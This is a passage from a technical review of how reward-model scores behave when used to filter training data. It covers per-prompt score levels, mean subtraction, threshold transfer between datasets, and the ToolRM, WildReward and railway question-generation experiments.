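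The researchers then removed each prompt's level. For each prompt, two small language models wrote six reference answers each, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these twelve answers from the scores of the four candidates. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. If the levels were only arbitrary offsets, removing them should have improved the selection.

| Reward model | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of selection replaced (%) | Average rating of added answers | Average rating of removed answers |
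|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50 | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Llama | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38 | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31 | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA-Mistral | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23 | 2.92 | 3.21 |

All six selections got worse. For the first model, subtraction replaced half of the selected answers with answers rated 0.66 points lower on average, so the average rating of the whole selection fell by 0.33 points.

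The levels were useful because some prompts had better answers than others. About 26% of the variation in the HelpSteer ratings was between prompts. When all four answers to a prompt are good, a filter should keep several of them, but subtracting a reference mean compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. After subtraction, filtering by the models' scores selected 29 to 102 fewer answers from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated answers.

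The reference answers were two to three times as long as the candidates, which might have distorted the baseline. But using the other three candidates as the baseline also lowered the average rating, by 0.14 to 0.21 points. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, showed the same pattern: their selections started at 3.23 and 3.26 and lost 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively.

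The result also held on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. Subtraction lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, it reduced the key content in the selection for five of the six models, though the drop was clear for only four.

### When score levels mislead

To see where the useful information came from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction and rescored the original answers. The scores still differed considerably between groups of four answers, but these differences now had little to do with quality. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the average score seems to depend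 on how well the answers fit their prompt.

Some of the remaining variation would cause a filter to discard too many answers to long prompts. On HelpSteer2, human ratings barely varied between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. In a wider comparison, all 17 models gave lower scores to answers to the longer half of the single-turn prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human raters found those answers about as helpful as the rest.

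Subtracting the level did not solve this problem. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, and centring each pair's scores on their average lowered the average rating of the selected 30% from 3.35–3.54 to 3.19–3.44. However, the worse answer of a pair made up 10% to 18% of the selected answers after centring, compared with 21% to 27% with raw scores. Centring may therefore suit selecting the better answer to each prompt, but it is a poor choice for selecting the best answers overall.

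### Accuracy within prompts does not guarantee good selection

To test whether a model can become more accurate within prompts and still select worse data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into two parts. For each answer to a prompt, let e be the score minus the human rating, and let ē be the average of e over all the answers to that prompt. Then:

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

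Suppose two answers have ratings of 3 and 1, and the model scores them 5 and 3. Both errors are 2, so the first term is 0 and the second is 4. The model gets the ranking and the gap right, so the whole loss comes from scoring both answers 2 points too high.

The researchers used three versions of this loss to train small reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One version used the correct average rating for each prompt, another shuffled the averages among prompts, and the third dropped the level term. They trained five models with each version and tested them on 1,123 new prompts.

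| Model size and training | Average rating of selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3 |
| 1.7B, shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7 |
| 1.7B, no level term | 3.23 | 76.1 |
| 0.6B, correct averages | 3.30 | 73.4 |
| 0.6B, shuffled averages | 3.18 | 73.7 |
| 0.6B, no level term | 3.20 | 74.2 |

At both sizes, the models without a level term were the most accurate within prompts but selected worse answers than the models trained on correct averages. The difference in selection is the better guide because it had the same direction in every matched pair of training runs, while the differences in accuracy are under one percentage point.

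A second experiment compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on HelpSteer2 pairs, again with 1.7-billion-parameter models. When each model picked the best of four answers to a HelpSteer prompt, the regression model's choices were rated only 0.016 points higher, which could easily be chance. When each selected 30% of the whole pool, the regression model's selection was rated 0.18 points higher. Wang and colleagues had found that the two methods gave similar accuracy on RewardBench, but that kind of benchmark cannot detect a difference in levels.

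Among the six released models, the three trained on ratings also selected slightly better answers (3.28 to 3.33) than the three trained on pairs (3.20 to 3.27). However, two of the models trained on ratings had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which may have given them an advantage.

Choosing among released models by selection quality instead of accuracy within prompts makes little practical difference. The researchers chose from nine models using half of the prompts and tested the choice on the other half. Choosing by selection quality gained 0.04 points on average, and this gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating. Those prompts cannot contribute to accuracy within prompts, because no answer is better than another. They still matter for filtering, because a filter should keep all four answers if they are excellent and none if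 they are poor.

A judge can also be better at comparing answers to different prompts than answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the answer GPT-5 rated highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought.

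Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore depended heavily on whether GPT-5 gave higher ratings to prompts whose answers were generally good. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of the comparisons within prompts were ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison helps to choose between two answers but does not produce a score for filtering a whole dataset.

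### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Selecting data by a fixed score threshold is more demanding than selecting a top fraction, because the scores must be comparable across datasets as well as across prompts.

For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The thresholds were reasonably stable on the other half, where they kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Only Skywork-Llama stayed close to 30%, at 32% or 33%.

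The HelpSteer2 answers came from other sources and may have been better, so keeping more of them is not necessarily a mistake. The answers above the threshold still averaged a rating between 3.19 and 3.39. But the share rated below 2 rose for every model, from 0.4–3.1% on the original half to 3.4–8.5% on HelpSteer2. A data maker who copies a threshold from another project should expect a different amount of data and possibly more bad examples. Rating a small sample of the new data by hand would show whether the threshold still makes sense.

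Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tried to build a reward model whose scores can be used with a single threshold across prompts. They took 186,000 answers from real chatbot conversations and had a language model infer each user's satisfaction from their follow-up messages. The four labels run from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

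One test of WildReward used 948 answers from different conversations, each with positive or negative user feedback, and measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one, regardless of the prompt. WildReward did clearly better than several models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same process as its training labels. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, its selection had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those of the other reward models.

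### Does a better selection train a better model?

These tests measure the ratings of the selected answers. Data makers care about what happens after training, and there is much less evidence about that.

In one small test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered preference data by raw scores and by centred scores, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared a little under half of their examples. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection, and neither of two LLM judges preferred either model.

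This doesn't show that the filters were equally good. The trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, so training had little measurable effect for a filter to improve. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one judge made the same choice on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, report a more encouraging result for tool calling, where a language model writes a structured request to software such as a booking system. They trained reward models on 180,000 examples, each with a correct and an incorrect call for the same user request. They then used the largest reward model, with 14 billion parameters, to score 16,000 training examples from other collections, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on all of these examples, a random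 half, and the highest-scoring half.

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning (%) | All 16,000 (%) | Random half (%) | Top-scored half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 49.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 38.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| NexusRaven | 64.8 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| API-Bank, level 1 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| SealTools | 37.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
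| Average | 54.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The top-scored half gave the best average, ahead of both the random half and the full dataset. The comparison with the random half matters most because both halves contain the same amount of data.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from API-Bank, where the top-scored half did 12 to 14 points better than the random half. On the other four benchmarks, the top-scored half averaged 61.3% and the random half 61.7%. API-Bank was also the only benchmark where fine-tuning did not help, since Llama did at least as well before fine-tuning. The filter seems to have removed examples that damaged an existing skill, which is useful but a narrower benefit than the average suggests. Agarwal and colleagues report only one random half and no repeated runs, so part of the gap could be because that half happened to be an unusually poor sample.

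Tool calls also suit this kind of filter unusually well, because a call is usually right or wrong and the reward model was trained on tool calls. Its training included the penalty from *Helping or Herding?*, which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. Since every pair had one correct and one incorrect call, the penalty should push correct calls above zero and incorrect ones below it, whatever the request. The researchers did not test how much the penalty contributed to the filtering result. Railway questions are not right or wrong in this way, and neither Nemotron nor Skywork was trained to judge questions.

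### Offsets in the railway experiment

In the template that Shahgir and colleagues used, an original question and its rewrite have the same prompt. If Nemotron gives every question about a certain passage 5 extra points, both versions get them:

(r(rewrite) + 5) − (r(original) + 5) = r(rewrite) − r(original)

An offset for each passage cannot explain why rewriting raised the scores, even in the box plots, which show whole groups of questions. Each rewritten set covers the same passages as its originals, so if rewriting had no effect, the two plots would be identical whatever the offsets were.

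The comparison between the rewrites and the experts' questions is more vulnerable to differences in topic. Many of the experts' questions are about accident reports, so if Nemotron happens to score questions on that topic low, the experts' questions would look worse for that reason alone.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested Nemotron and a later version of the same Skywork model on HelpSteer. They found that differences between prompts accounted for 57% of the variation in Nemotron's scores and 64% in the Skywork model's. Nemotron scored answers to longer HelpSteer2 prompts 0.32 standard deviations lower, while the Skywork model showed almost no difference (0.02). The lengths of the railway passages could therefore affect the two models' results differently, although these figures are for ordinary chatbot answers.

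Shahgir and colleagues could remove this uncertainty with their existing data by comparing each expert question only with rewrites about the same passage. The same approach would improve the comparison between generators. Offsets cancel in the generators' averages only if each generator wrote the same proportion of its questions about each passage, and ExpertGenQA covered far more topics than MDCure.

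Someone filtering the questions has to decide how to treat differences in score level between passages. Keeping the highest-scoring questions from the whole collection would use any real information about which passages lead to good questions, but it could leave some passages with none. Keeping the best two questions for each passage avoids that and is unaffected by offsets between passages, but it keeps two questions even for a passage that has no good ones. Yu and colleagues similarly compared synthetic instructions only within a category, to preserve the mix of topics.

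A quota for each passage seems safer for a retrieval model, which has to find every passage a user might need. The Poolwise results favour raw scores, but only for answers, and they measure average quality, not how much of the subject the selection covers. To settle this question for the railway data, the researchers could follow the ToolRM design and train their small retrieval model separately on the top-scoring half of the questions overall, the top-scoring half for each passage, and a random half.

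A quota of one question per passage would not remove the advantage of the rewrites. Suppose one passage has an original that scores 1 and a rewrite that scores 5, while another has an original that scores 3 and a rewrite that scores 7. Subtracting each passage's average gives −2 for both originals and 2 for both rewrites. This removes the difference between the passages, but a filter that keeps the highest-scoring question for each passage still chooses both rewrites.
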